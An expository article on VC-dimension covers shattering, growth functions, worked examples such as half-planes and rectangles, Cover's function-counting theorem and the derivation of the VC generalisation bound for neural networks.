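# VC-dimension: measuring what a function class can separate, and comparing neural networks by it

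## Function classes, labelled inputs and what shattering means

The Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, or VC-dimension, measures how flexible a family of yes/no classifiers is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the family can split into two groups in every possible way, or infinity if there is no largest such set. It is named after the Soviet mathematicians Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, who began the theory in the 1960s. Computer scientists and statisticians use it to estimate how many examples a learning method needs. It also gives a way to compare neural network architectures before training.

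### Inputs, labels and the function class of a model

An input (a stimulus, in psychology) is whatever the classifier receives, such as a number, a list of measurements or an image. The output is a label, 1 for yes and 0 for no. A classifier is therefore a function from the set $X$ of possible inputs to $\{0,1\}$.

Most models have adjustable numbers that are set by training. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues introduce the subject in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* with a simple case, a rule for deciding whether a man is of "medium build". The rule answers yes if his weight and height each lie between two limits. Limits of 150 and 185 pounds for weight, and 5'4" and 6'0" for height, define one function, and changing any limit gives a different one.

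A model's function class, written $H$, is the set of all functions the model can compute as its adjustable numbers vary. For the rule about build, $H$ is the set of all upright rectangles in the plane of weight and height. For a neural network, the adjustable numbers are the weights, and $H$ includes even functions that no training procedure would reach.

### Shattering, the growth function and VC-dimension

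Fix $m$ inputs $x_1,\dots,x_m$. Each function in $H$ assigns them $m$ binary labels, called a labelling. Even an infinite class produces at most $2^m$ labellings of these inputs, since functions that differ elsewhere may agree on them. If all $2^m$ occur, $H$ shatters the set of inputs.

The growth function records the largest number of labellings that the class can produce on any $m$ inputs. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, write it as

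$$\Pi_H(m) = \max_{x_1,\dots,x_m \in X} \left|\{(h(x_1),\dots,h(x_m)) : h \in H\}\right|.$$

The VC-dimension of $H$ is then the largest $m$ for which $\Pi_H(m) = 2^m$. If there is no largest $m$, it is infinite.

### Thresholds and intervals on a line

Let the inputs be real numbers. A threshold function has one adjustable number $a$, and gives the label 1 to every $x \ge a$ and 0 to the rest. An interval function has two adjustable numbers and gives the label 1 to the points between them. On a single input, both classes can produce either label. On two inputs $x_1 < x_2$ they differ:

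| Labels of $x_1, x_2$ | Threshold | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | $a$ above $x_2$ | an interval that misses both |
| 0, 1 | $a$ above $x_1$, and at or below $x_2$ | a short interval around $x_2$ |
| 1, 0 | impossible | a short interval around $x_1$ |
| 1, 1 | $a$ at or below $x_1$ | an interval that covers both |

The third row fails for thresholds because a threshold function never drops from 1 back to 0 as $x$ increases. The same argument applies to any two points, so no set of two inputs can be shattered, and the VC-dimension of thresholds is 1.

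Intervals shatter two inputs. On three inputs $x_1 < x_2 < x_3$ they produce the seven labellings 000, 100, 010, 001, 110, 011 and 111, but not 101, because any interval that contains $x_1$ and $x_3$ also contains $x_2$. This holds wherever the three inputs lie, so the VC-dimension of intervals is 2.

The growth function for thresholds is $m+1$, because the switch from 0 to 1 can fall in $m+1$ places among $m$ distinct inputs. For intervals it is $m(m+1)/2 + 1$, the number of runs of neighbouring points an interval can pick out, including the empty run. On ten inputs, thresholds produce 11 labellings and intervals produce 56, out of 1,024 possible labellings.

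Slow growth like this occurs in any class that, at some size, shatters no set of points. Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, proved that a growth function either equals $2^m$ for every $m$ or never exceeds $m^n + 1$, where $n$ is the first size at which the count falls short of $2^n$. Their example of the first kind is the class of all open subsets of the segment from 0 to 1. An open set can consist of many small separate pieces, so it can contain any chosen points from a finite collection and exclude the rest. The class therefore has infinite VC-dimension.

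### The order of the quantifiers

People new to the definition often confuse what they have to prove. Showing that the VC-dimension is at least d requires finding only one set of d inputs that the class shatters, while showing that it is at most d requires proving that the class shatters no set of d + 1 inputs.

- To show that the VC-dimension is at least $d$, it is enough to find one set of $d$ inputs such that, for every labelling of that set, some function in the class produces it.
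- To show that it is at most $d$, one must prove that every set of $d+1$ inputs has some labelling that no function in the class produces.

The definition in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Vapnik-Chervonenkis class* requires the class to shatter "at least one set" of the given size, so it doesn't matter if other sets of that size fail. For example, suppose each disc in the plane gives the label 1 to the points inside it. If three points lie on a straight line, no disc contains the outer two without the middle one, so discs do not shatter that set. If the three points form an equilateral triangle, discs can pick out none of them, any one, any two, or all three. Discs therefore shatter the triangle's three points, which is enough to show that their VC-dimension is at least 3.

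To show that a function class shatters a set of inputs, we must first fix the inputs and then, for each possible labelling of them, find a function in the class that produces it. Changing the inputs to suit each labelling would not show that the class shatters any one set.

The second half requires checking only sets of size $d+1$. As Sutherland (2025) points out in *Growth Functions and VC Dimension*, a class that shatters a set also shatters every subset of it, so a class that shatters no set of size $d+1$ shatters no larger set either.

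### What the number describes

VC-dimension is the largest number of inputs, or stimuli, that a class can separate in every possible way. It is a property of the class, not of a single trained function. A trained network with fixed weights gives only one labelling of any set of inputs, so a class containing only this function would shatter only the empty set and have a VC-dimension of 0, however complex the function.

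Two copies of the same network have the same VC-dimension even if one has learned to recognise tumours and the other has memorised random labels. Training cannot lower the VC-dimension of an architecture. A claim that training lowers VC-dimension has to be about a smaller class, such as the functions the network can compute with small weights.

VC-dimension measures what a function class can do on the most favourable inputs. If a class of image classifiers has VC-dimension 100, it can label some set of 100 images in every possible way. It may not be able to do this for a particular set of 100 photographs, or even of 50.

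### Learning from examples

In the standard set-up, a learner receives $m$ examples $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_m,y_m)$, each an input with its correct label. The examples come independently from a fixed probability distribution $D$, which the learner does not know, and future examples will also come from $D$. The label need not be a function of the input. For example, two men of the same height and weight might reasonably have different labels for their build.

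For a function $h$, the training error is the share of mistakes on the examples used for fitting,

$$\text{training error}(h) = \frac{1}{m}\,\left|\{i : h(x_i) \neq y_i\}\right|,$$

and the test error is the probability of a mistake on a new example from $D$,

$$\text{test error}(h) = P_{(x,y)\sim D}\,(h(x) \neq y).$$

The generalisation gap is the test error minus the training error. The learner can compute only the training error, but the test error is the one that matters in use.

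For the rule about build, Blumer and colleagues analyse a simple learner that returns the smallest rectangle containing all the positive examples. If the correct rule is a rectangle, this learner has zero training error, and they show that $(4/\varepsilon)\ln(4/\delta)$ examples are enough to keep its test error below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. For instance, 176 examples are enough to keep the test error below 10% with probability at least 95%, whatever the distribution of heights and weights.

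A learner that only memorizes its training examples does much worse. It outputs the stored label for each input it has stored and 0 for every other input. Its training error is zero as long as no input appears with two different labels. If inputs practically never repeat and half of all labels are 1, its test error is 50%, no better than tossing a coin. This is an extreme case of overfitting, in which a function fits the training examples well and new examples badly. The learner's function class contains every function that gives the label 1 to finitely many inputs and 0 to the rest, so it shatters every finite set and has infinite VC-dimension.

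The rectangle learner and the memoriser both choose their function after seeing the data, which makes the analysis hard. For a function fixed in advance, the law of large numbers implies that training error converges to test error as $m$ grows. But a learner may pick a function whose training error happens to be misleading. One remedy is uniform convergence, meaning that training error and test error are close for every function in the class at once. A finite VC-dimension guarantees uniform convergence once there are enough examples.

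A model is overparameterised if it has more adjustable weights than training examples. For example, a network with a million weights and 50,000 training images has twenty weights per image. Large overparameterised networks often predict well on new examples, although one might expect them only to memorise the training data.

### The parts of a feedforward network

A feedforward network is a set of computing units joined by one-way connections that never form a loop. In the notation of Bartlett and colleagues, each connection carries a weight and each unit has one further adjustable number, its bias. Three quantities describe the size of the network:

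- $W$, the number of weights, biases included
- $U$, the number of computing units
- $L$, the number of layers, meaning the length of the longest path from an input to the output

A unit receives a list of numbers $x$ from earlier units or from the input, multiplies each by the weight on its connection, adds the results and the bias $b$, and so obtains $z = w \cdot x + b$. It then applies a fixed activation function to $z$ and passes the result on. Three activation functions recur in the theory:

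- The threshold function gives 1 if $z > 0$ and 0 otherwise, so its graph consists of two flat pieces.
- The ReLU, or rectified linear unit, gives $\max\{0, z\}$, which is flat up to zero and then rises in a straight line.
- The sigmoid gives $1/(1+e^{-z})$, a smooth curve that climbs from 0 to 1.

The last unit usually has no activation function and outputs its $z$, a real number. The label is 1 if this number is above zero and 0 otherwise.

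A small example network has one input $x$, two threshold units and an output unit that combines their results. The first unit computes whether $x - 2 > 0$ and the second whether $x - 5 > 0$. The output unit subtracts the second result and a further 0.5 from the first, so its output is positive exactly when $x$ is above 2 and no higher than 5. With these weights, the network computes an interval function. It has $W = 7$ (four weights and three biases), $U = 3$ and $L = 2$.

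Reversing every sign in the output unit gives the label 1 outside the interval and 0 inside it. This produces the labelling 101, which intervals cannot, so the network shatters any three distinct points on the line. As $x$ moves along the line, each of the two hidden threshold units switches at most once, so the label changes at most twice. The network therefore cannot shatter four points, because the labelling 0101 needs three changes. Its VC-dimension is 3, less than half its number of weights.

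VC-dimension has counterparts for outputs other than yes and no. For real-valued outputs, the pseudodimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that can each be assigned a threshold so that, for every subset, some function in the class is above the thresholds on that subset and at or below them on the rest. *Sample Complexity of Agnostic Multiclass Classification* (Cohen, Erez and colleagues, 2025) defines the Natarajan dimension, which is used for more than two labels, as the size of the largest set of inputs that has two labellings, different at every input, such that for every subset some function in the class matches the first labelling on that subset and the second on the rest.

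### Where the idea came from

The frequency of a single event in repeated trials approaches its probability. Vapnik and Chervonenkis asked when this happens simultaneously for a whole class of events, with every frequency measured on the same sample. This applies to learning because "this function makes a mistake" is an event, so a function class supplies one such event for each function.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis had drafted their results by July 1966. They announced them in a short note in 1968 and published the proofs later (Vapnik and Chervonenkis, 1971). Learning machines were already a popular subject at their institute in Moscow. Bottou notes in *In hindsight* (2013) that the introduction to the 1968 note describes a uniform law of large numbers as "necessary in the construction of learning algorithms". The note defines the growth function but does not yet spell out the VC-dimension.

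Other people introduced the vocabulary later. *About the origins of the VC lemma* (Bottou, 2011) credits the expression "shattered sets" to the statistician Michael Steele. The mathematician Richard Dudley told Bottou that he had coined the abbreviation "VC" but did not know who first used "VC dimension" in its present sense.

In 1989 Blumer and colleagues proved that, apart from trivial classes and some technical exceptions, a class is learnable exactly when its VC-dimension is finite. They used a version of the computer scientist Leslie Valiant's model of learning. In their version, a class is learnable if some learner can bring the test error below any chosen level, with any chosen probability short of certainty, from a number of examples that doesn't depend on the distribution of the inputs or on which function in the class is correct.

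## Working out the VC-dimension of a simple class by hand

The VC-dimension of a simple class can be found by hand. In *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) do this for several classes by finding one set of $d$ inputs that the class shatters, then proving that it shatters no set of $d+1$. The second step is usually harder because the proof has to cover every arrangement of the inputs. It normally works by taking an arbitrary set of $d+1$ inputs and finding a labelling that no function in the class produces.

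### Half-planes

A half-plane classifier divides the plane with a straight line and gives the label 1 to the points on one side. It has three adjustable numbers, $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$, and the side labelled 1 is where $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b > 0$. A single threshold unit with two inputs computes this kind of function.

Three points that do not lie on one line have eight possible labellings. In two of them, all three points have the same label, and a line that passes outside the triangle produces either one. In the other six, one point differs from the other two, and a line can separate it from them, with the label 1 on whichever side is needed. The VC-dimension is therefore at least 3.

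For four points, the textbook chapter *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension* splits the problem into cases based on the points' convex hull, the region inside a rubber band stretched around them.

- If all four points are corners of the hull, give the label 1 to one diagonally opposite pair and 0 to the other. A half-plane that contains both ends of a diagonal contains the whole diagonal. The two diagonals cross, so the crossing point would have to be on both sides of the line.
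- If three points are corners and the fourth is inside the triangle, give the corners the label 1 and the inner point 0. Any half-plane that contains the corners contains the whole triangle.
- If three of the points lie on one line, give the outer two the label 1 and the middle one 0. This fails for the same reason.

Half-planes therefore shatter no set of four points, and their VC-dimension is 3.

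### Half-spaces in any number of dimensions

With $d$ measurements per input, the dividing line becomes a hyperplane (the set of points where $w \cdot x + b = 0$), and the half-plane becomes a half-space. The VC-dimension of half-spaces is $d+1$.

The origin and the $d$ points $e_1,\dots,e_d$ form a shattered set, where $e_i$ has a 1 in position $i$ and 0 everywhere else. Let $y_0,\dots,y_d$ be the desired labels, with $+1$ for yes and $-1$ for no, and set $w = (y_1,\dots,y_d)$ and $b = y_0/2$. Then $w \cdot x + b$ equals $y_0/2$ at the origin and $y_i + y_0/2$ at $e_i$. Adding or subtracting a half cannot change the sign of $+1$ or $-1$, so every point gets the desired label.

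The proof that no larger set works uses Radon's theorem: any $d+2$ points in $d$ dimensions can be divided into two groups whose convex hulls overlap. To prove it, look for numbers $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_{d+2}$, not all zero, such that

$$\sum_i \alpha_i x_i = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_i \alpha_i = 0.$$

The first condition is $d$ equations, one for each coordinate, and the second adds one more. There are $d+2$ unknowns and only $d+1$ equations, so a solution exists. Because the $\alpha_i$ sum to zero, some are positive and some negative. Let $I$ be the group of points with positive $\alpha_i$, let $J$ be the rest, and let $s$ be the sum of the positive ones. Rearranging gives

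$$\sum_{i \in I} \frac{\alpha_i}{s}\, x_i = \sum_{j \in J} \frac{-\alpha_j}{s}\, x_j.$$

Each side is a weighted average of the points in one group, so this point lies in both convex hulls.

Suppose a half-space gives the label 1 to every point in $I$ and 0 to every point in $J$. Then $w \cdot x + b$ is positive at every weighted average of points in $I$, and zero or negative at every weighted average of points in $J$. The shared point is a weighted average of both kinds, so $w \cdot x + b$ would have to be positive there and also zero or negative, which is impossible. Therefore no half-space produces this labelling.

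For example, the corners $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$ of a square have the solution $1, -1, -1, 1$. The two groups are the diagonally opposite pairs, and their hulls meet at the centre of the square. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show that the VC-dimension drops from $d+1$ to $d$ if the boundary has to pass through the origin, so that $b = 0$.

Discs also have VC-dimension 3, the same as half-planes. The dimension is at least 3 because discs shatter the corners of an equilateral triangle, and Radon's theorem shows that they cannot shatter four points. A disc with centre $c$ and radius $r$ contains the points where $r^2 - |x-c|^2$ is positive. If discs shattered four points, one disc would contain only the first of Radon's two groups and another would contain only the second. Subtracting the second disc's expression from the first's cancels the $|x|^2$ terms and leaves an expression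 of the form $w \cdot x + b$ that is positive on the first group and negative on the second. A straight line would then separate the groups, which Radon's theorem rules out.

### Upright rectangles

An upright rectangle gives the label 1 to the points inside it or on its edge. To check whether some rectangle picks out a given subset of points, we can draw the smallest upright rectangle around the subset. Any other upright rectangle that contains the subset also contains this one, so the subset can be picked out exactly when the smallest rectangle contains none of the other points.

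The four points $(0,1)$, $(1,0)$, $(0,-1)$ and $(-1,0)$ form a diamond and pass this test for all 16 labellings. For instance, the smallest rectangle containing the top and bottom points is the vertical segment between them, which misses the left and right points.

For the upper bound, take any five points and choose a leftmost, a rightmost, a highest and a lowest one. At least one point remains. Label the chosen points 1 and a remaining point 0. Any rectangle that contains the chosen points covers the full width and height of the set, so it also contains the remaining point. The VC-dimension is therefore 4, as it is for Blumer and colleagues' rule about build. In $d$ dimensions there are two extreme points for each coordinate, and the same argument gives $2d$.

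### Finite classes

A class $H$ with finitely many functions has VC-dimension at most $\log_2 |H|$. To shatter $d$ inputs, $H$ needs at least $2^d$ different functions, one for each labelling, so $2^d \le |H|$ and $d \le \log_2 |H|$.

Some finite classes have the largest VC-dimension their size allows. The parity functions on strings of $n$ bits are an example. Each one gives the label 1 if an odd number of the positions in a chosen set contain a 1. There are $2^n$ ways to choose the set, and shattering $m$ strings takes at least $2^m$ functions, so the VC-dimension is at most $n$. It is exactly $n$ because the class shatters the $n$ strings that contain a single 1. Each of these strings gets the label 1 exactly when the position of its 1 is in the set, so every labeling is possible.

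Other classes have a VC-dimension far below the limit set by their size. For example, there are 1,024 threshold functions on the whole numbers from 1 to 1,024, so the limit is log₂ 1,024 = 10, but the VC-dimension of the class is 1.

Conjunctions are rules such as "bit 1 is on and bit 4 is off". Each of the $n$ bits can be required to be on, required to be off or ignored. Together with the rule that always answers no, this gives at most $3^n + 1$ functions. For ten bits, this count limits the VC-dimension to at most 15, but Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David outline a proof that it is 10. Conjunctions shatter the ten strings that contain a single 1, since a rule can reject any subset of them and accept the rest by requiring the "on" bit of each rejected string to be off.

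Suppose the rules also shattered some set of eleven strings. For each string, some rule would reject it and accept the other ten, so that rule would include a requirement that only this string in the set violates. There would be eleven such requirements on ten bits, so two of them would concern the same bit. If the two requirements are the same, the same strings violate both, but each requirement is violated by a different string in the set. If they are opposite, every string violates one of them, but nine of the eleven strings satisfy both. Both cases are contradictory, so the rules cannot shatter any set of eleven strings.

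### Why counting parameters can mislead

Thresholds, intervals and upright rectangles have VC-dimensions 1, 2 and 4, which match their numbers of adjustable parameters. This match doesn't hold in general, because the number of parameters changes with how we write the functions down, while the VC-dimension depends only on the functions themselves. For example, half-planes have three parameters when written with $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$, but an angle and a distance from the origin are enough to describe the same lines and which side gets the label 1.

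A class with one parameter can even have infinite VC-dimension. For each real number $a$, let a function give the label 1 to $x$ if $\sin(ax) > 0$ and 0 otherwise. For any $m$, this class shatters the points

$$x_i = 2^{-i}, \qquad i = 1,\dots,m.$$

Given any desired labels $y_1,\dots,y_m$, each 0 or 1, choose

$$a = \pi\Bigl(1 + \sum_{j=1}^{m} (1-y_j)\,2^j\Bigr).$$

To see why this works, multiply $a$ by $x_i$ and divide by $\pi$. The result is

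$$2^{-i} + \sum_{j=1}^{m}(1-y_j)\,2^{j-i}.$$

The terms with $j > i$ are even integers, which do not affect the sine because it repeats every $2\pi$. The term with $j = i$ is $1-y_i$. The terms with $j < i$, together with $2^{-i}$, add up to a number strictly between 0 and 1. So, ignoring multiples of $2\pi$, $ax_i$ lies between 0 and $\pi$ if $y_i = 1$, where the sine is positive, and between $\pi$ and $2\pi$ if $y_i = 0$, where it is negative.

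For example, to give the points $1/2$, $1/4$ and $1/8$ the labels 1, 0 and 1, set $a = 5\pi$. The sines of $5\pi/2$, $5\pi/4$ and $5\pi/8$ are positive, negative and positive.

The binary digits of $a$ store the labels, so each additional point requires one more digit. For 20 points, $a$ may have to be as large as $2{,}097{,}151\,\pi$. If a computer stores $a$ in 32 bits, there are at most $2^{32}$ functions, so the VC-dimension is at most 32. Limiting the inputs can also make the VC-dimension finite. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (Huang and Li, 2025) notes that the sine class has infinite VC-dimension even on whole numbers, but proves finite bounds for two-layer networks with sine activations when the inputs are whole numbers of limited size.

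The number of parameters can also be far higher than the VC-dimension. Consider a purely linear network, in which each hidden unit passes on its weighted sum without applying an activation function. It has 784 inputs (one for each pixel of a 28 by 28 image), 1,000 hidden units and one output unit. The hidden layer has 784,000 weights and 1,000 biases, and the output unit has 1,000 weights and one bias, for a total of 786,001 parameters.

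Let the hidden layer compute $Ax + c$, and let the output unit have weights $v$ and bias $b$. The output is

$$v \cdot (Ax + c) + b = (A^{\top}v) \cdot x + (v \cdot c + b).$$

The network's output is a single weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The network can produce any such sum, for instance by computing it in one hidden unit and giving the other 999 an output weight of zero. Its function class is therefore the class of half-spaces in 784 dimensions, which has VC-dimension 785. Each additional linear layer of the same width would add about a million parameters and leave the VC-dimension unchanged.

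### How many labellings of a typical set are possible

The VC-dimension describes the best-placed set of inputs, but for half-spaces we can also count exactly how many labellings are possible for almost any other set. *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (Cover, 1964) gives this count and traces its proof to the mathematician Ludwig Schläfli. Cover's 1965 journal article made the count widely known.

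The count applies to points in general position, which for lines in the plane means that no three points lie on one line. Points drawn at random from a smooth distribution are in general position with probability 1. Let $W$ be the number of weights, including the bias, so that $W = 3$ for lines in the plane. The number of labellings of $m$ points that a half-space can produce is

$$C(m, W) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{W-1}\binom{m-1}{k}.$$

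Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the formula by adding one point at a time. Each possible labelling of the first $m$ points extends to the new point in at least one way. It extends in two ways if some boundary that produces the labelling passes through the new point, because a slight shift of the boundary then puts the point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one weight, so this happens for $C(m, W-1)$ labellings. Hence

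$$C(m+1, W) = C(m, W) + C(m, W-1).$$

For three points in the plane, all eight labellings are possible. For six of them, a line that produces the labelling can pass through a given fourth point, so four points have $8 + 6 = 14$ possible labellings. Continuing in this way gives the following numbers:

| Points in the plane | All labellings | Labellings a line can produce | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
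| 3 | 8 | 8 | 100% |
| 4 | 16 | 14 | 87.5% |
| 5 | 32 | 22 | 69% |
| 6 | 64 | 32 | 50% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 92 | 9% |

Lines cannot shatter any set of four points, but they can produce all but two of the labellings when the points are in general position. Likewise, in any number of dimensions, exactly two labellings of $W+1$ points in general position are impossible.

The share reaches one half at six points, which is two points per weight, and the same ratio holds for any number of weights $W$. Dividing $C(m,W)$ by $2^m$ gives the probability of getting at most $W-1$ heads in $m-1$ tosses of a fair coin. When $m = 2W$, there are $2W-1$ tosses, so either at most $W-1$ are heads or at most $W-1$ are tails. Exactly one of these must happen, and they are equally likely, so each has probability one half.

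Cover therefore describes a linear threshold unit as having a capacity of two patterns per weight. If we add randomly labelled points one by one until no half-space can produce the labelling, the average number of points we can fit is $2W$. This result confirmed Koford's conjecture.

When a unit has many weights, the fraction of labellings it can produce falls sharply from nearly all to almost none as points are added. The linear network for images has the same function class as a unit with 785 weights, so its capacity is 1,570 points. For points in general position, it can produce about 96% of all labellings of 1,500 points, but fewer than one in a thousand labellings of 1,700 points.

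The count also applies to curved boundaries whose equations are linear in the adjustable numbers. For example, a general quadratic curve in the plane has six coefficients, so its capacity is 12 points.

Boundaries that fit the same training examples can give a new point different labels, and Cover calls such a point ambiguous. A new point is ambiguous for a fraction $C(m,W-1)/C(m,W)$ of the labellings of the training examples that a half-space can produce. For six training points in the plane, this is 12 out of 32, or 37.5%. With many weights, almost every new point is ambiguous until there are more than two training examples per weight, and about half are still ambiguous at three per weight. New points may be ambiguous less often in real data, because Cover's calculation ignores any tendency of examples from the same category to lie close together.

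### Some set, most sets and every set

Finding one set that a class does not shatter does not show that its VC-dimension is small, because the class may shatter another set of the same size. For example, upright rectangles do not shatter the four corners of an upright square, because any rectangle that contains two opposite corners contains all four. Their VC-dimension is still 4, because they shatter the diamond.

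Even the sine class, whose VC-dimension is infinite, does not shatter the points 1, 2, 3 and 4, because it cannot give them the labels 1, 1, 0 and 1. Up to multiples of $2\pi$, the first two labels require $a$ to lie between 0 and $\pi/2$. The third requires $a$ to be at least $\pi/3$. Then $4a$ lies between $4\pi/3$ and $2\pi$, where the sine is negative, so the fourth point gets the label 0.

It is also easy to confuse statements about some set, most sets and every set. For half-planes:

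- They shatter some set of three points, which is what the VC-dimension records.
- They shatter most sets of three points, since three random points almost never lie on one line.
- They do not shatter every set of three points, but they do shatter every set of two distinct points.

Cover's capacity concerns most labellings of a typical set, so it can be larger than the VC-dimension. A network has a VC-dimension of at least 50,000 only if it can produce every labelling of some set of 50,000 inputs, so fitting one random labelling of 50,000 images does not prove that it does.

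### Counting separable stimuli in neuroscience

Neuroscientists use this capacity to study how easily one brain area could read information from another. If they record $N$ neurons, each stimulus is a point in $N$ dimensions whose coordinates are the neurons' firing rates. A linear readout compares a weighted sum of these rates with a threshold. With the threshold fixed at zero, it has $N$ weights and can typically separate up to about $2N$ randomly labelled stimuli. But an animal has to recognise an object from different angles and distances, so each object corresponds to a group of points, called a perceptual manifold. SueYeon Chung, Daniel Lee and Haim Sompolinsky extended the idea of capacity from single points to these groups. Cover's count gives the capacity in the extreme case where each of $P$ groups extends without limit in $D$ directions. The boundary must run parallel to all $PD$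 directions, which leaves $N - PD$ weights to separate the groups. The capacity is therefore $P = 2(N - PD)$, which simplifies to $P = 2N/(1+2D)$. With 1,000 neurons, a linear readout can separate about 2,000 single stimuli but only about 182 objects that each vary without limit in five directions. For groups of limited size, the capacity lies between these two numbers.

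## Turning a VC-dimension into a guarantee on test error

Cover's formula counts the labellings that half-spaces can produce on a typical set of $m$ points. Most other classes have no such formula, but the VC-dimension alone limits how many labellings a class can produce. If that number is small compared with $2^m$, the number of all possible labellings, then on a large enough sample the training error is probably close to the test error for every function in the class.

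From here on, $n$ is the number of training examples. We still write the growth function in terms of $m$, because the proof below applies it to $m = 2n$ inputs.

### The Sauer-Shelah lemma

If a class $H$ has VC-dimension $d$, then for every $m$

$$\Pi_H(m) \le \sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{m}{i}.$$

The right-hand side is the number of ways to choose at most $d$ of the $m$ inputs. With $d = 3$ and 100 inputs, it is $1 + 100 + 4{,}950 + 161{,}700 = 166{,}751$, compared with about $10^{30}$ possible labellings. Vapnik and Chervonenkis's simpler limit, $m^{d+1} + 1$, gives 100,000,001. Norbert Sauer and Saharon Shelah published the lemma independently in 1972.

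The proof sets one input aside. List the labellings that the class produces on $m$ inputs and delete the last label from each. Some shortened labellings now appear twice, because the class produced them with both a 0 and a 1 at the end. The original number of labellings is therefore the number of distinct shortened labellings plus the number that appear twice. The distinct ones are labellings of $m-1$ inputs by a class of VC-dimension at most $d$. Those that appear twice cannot shatter any $d$ of the $m-1$ inputs, since adding the last input would give $d+1$ inputs that $H$ shatters. If $B(m,d)$ is the largest possible number of labellings, then

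$$B(m,d) \le B(m-1,d) + B(m-1,d-1).$$

The sums of binomial coefficients satisfy the same recurrence with equality, by Pascal's rule. Since $B(m,0) = B(0,d) = 1$, the lemma follows by induction.

Thresholds and intervals reach the limit. Half-planes, with $d = 3$, stay well below it on 100 points, where they produce at most 9,902 labellings.

For $m \ge d$, the sum is at most $(em/d)^d$, which is easier to use. Up to $m = d$, each new input can double the number of labellings. Beyond that, doubling the number of inputs multiplies this bound by only $2^d$.

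### The proof of the VC bound

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities, implies that the test error of a function fixed in advance exceeds its training error by $\varepsilon$ or more with probability at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. For a class of $M$ functions, adding up these bounds shows that the probability of such a gap for at least one function is at most $Me^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. This bound is useless for an infinite class, so the proof has to replace the functions with something finite. Seldin's textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the full argument.

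Start by imagining a second sample of $n$ examples from the same source, called a ghost sample because nobody has to collect it. Suppose some function $h$ has a test error at least $\varepsilon$ above its training error. The ghost sample played no part in picking out $h$, so the error of $h$ on it is probably close to the test error. With probability at least one half it is no more than $\varepsilon/2$ below, unless $n$ is so small that the final bound is vacuous anyway. The ghost error is then at least $\varepsilon/2$ above the training error. Hence

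$$P(\text{some } h \text{ has test error} - \text{training error} \ge \varepsilon) \le 2\,P(\text{some } h \text{ has ghost error} - \text{training error} \ge \varepsilon/2).$$

The right-hand side involves only $2n$ examples instead of the whole source.

We pair each training example with a ghost example. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes tossing a coin for each pair to decide which example belongs to which sample. These swaps change no probabilities, because all $2n$ examples come independently from the same distribution. We then fix the $2n$ examples and one labelling of them. If the labelling is wrong on exactly one example of a pair, that pair adds $1/n$ or $-1/n$ to the difference between the two samples' errors, depending on the coin. The other pairs add nothing. The difference reaches $\varepsilon/2$ only if the coins fall heavily to one side, which by Hoeffding's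 inequality has probability at most $e^{-n\varepsilon^2/8}$.

Two functions that label all $2n$ inputs alike make the same mistakes on both samples. So there are at most $\Pi_H(2n)$ cases to consider, however many functions the class contains. Adding up their failure probabilities gives $\Pi_H(2n)\,e^{-n\varepsilon^2/8}$. The ghost-sample step doubles this, and covering training errors that are too high as well as too low doubles it again:

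$$P(\text{some } h \text{ has } |\text{test error} - \text{training error}| > \varepsilon) \le 4\,\Pi_H(2n)\,e^{-n\varepsilon^2/8}.$$

If the VC-dimension is infinite, $\Pi_H(2n) = 4^n$, which outgrows the exponential factor for every $\varepsilon$ up to 1. If it is finite, the exponential factor eventually wins. Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$, solving for $\varepsilon$ and using the Sauer-Shelah lemma gives the VC bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every function in the class satisfies

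$$\text{generalisation gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{8\left(d\ln\frac{2en}{d} + \ln\frac{4}{\delta}\right)}{n}}.$$

### Two worked cases

Take $\delta = 0.05$, so that the guarantee holds with probability at least 95%.

With $d = 10$ and $n = 10{,}000$, the term $d\ln(2en/d)$ is about 86 and $\ln(4/\delta)$ is about 4.4. The bound is $\sqrt{8 \times 90.4/10{,}000}$, or about 0.27. A function with a training error of 5% therefore has a test error of at most 32%.

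For a linear classifier on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels per image, $d = 785$ and $n = 60{,}000$, so the bound is about 0.79. This guarantee is nearly worthless, because always answering "no" or tossing a coin would often do better than a test error of 79%. Yet when a linear classifier is trained to pick out one digit, its error on new images is usually within about one percentage point of its training error.

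Part of the looseness comes from the proof. *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension* also derives a bound by measuring how well the class can fit random labels:

$$\text{generalisation gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{2d\ln\frac{en}{d}}{n}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}.$$

This gives about 0.14 in the first case and 0.38 in the second. Catoni also obtains better constants in *Improved Vapnik Cervonenkis bounds*, with a proof that avoids the symmetrisation step.

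With better constants, the formula would still be loose because it depends only on $d$, $n$ and $\delta$. It gives the same value for clean digit images, randomly labelled ones and the worst-case data distribution. Margin-based bounds use more information about the trained function and can be smaller.

### The sharper bound for low training error

The VC bound on the gap between training and test error is the same whether the training error is 0% or 40%, but a very low training error supports a tighter bound. Suppose a labelling makes no mistakes on the training sample and $k$ on the ghost sample. The coin tosses in the proof must then have put all $k$ mistakes on the ghost side of their pairs, which happens with probability $2^{-k}$. A function with test error $\varepsilon$ typically makes at least $\varepsilon n/2$ mistakes on the ghost sample, so the failure probability falls like $2^{-\varepsilon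 n/2}$. For small $\varepsilon$ this is much faster than $e^{-n\varepsilon^2/8}$. *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization* (2024) uses this version of the argument for the case where some function in the class is perfect.

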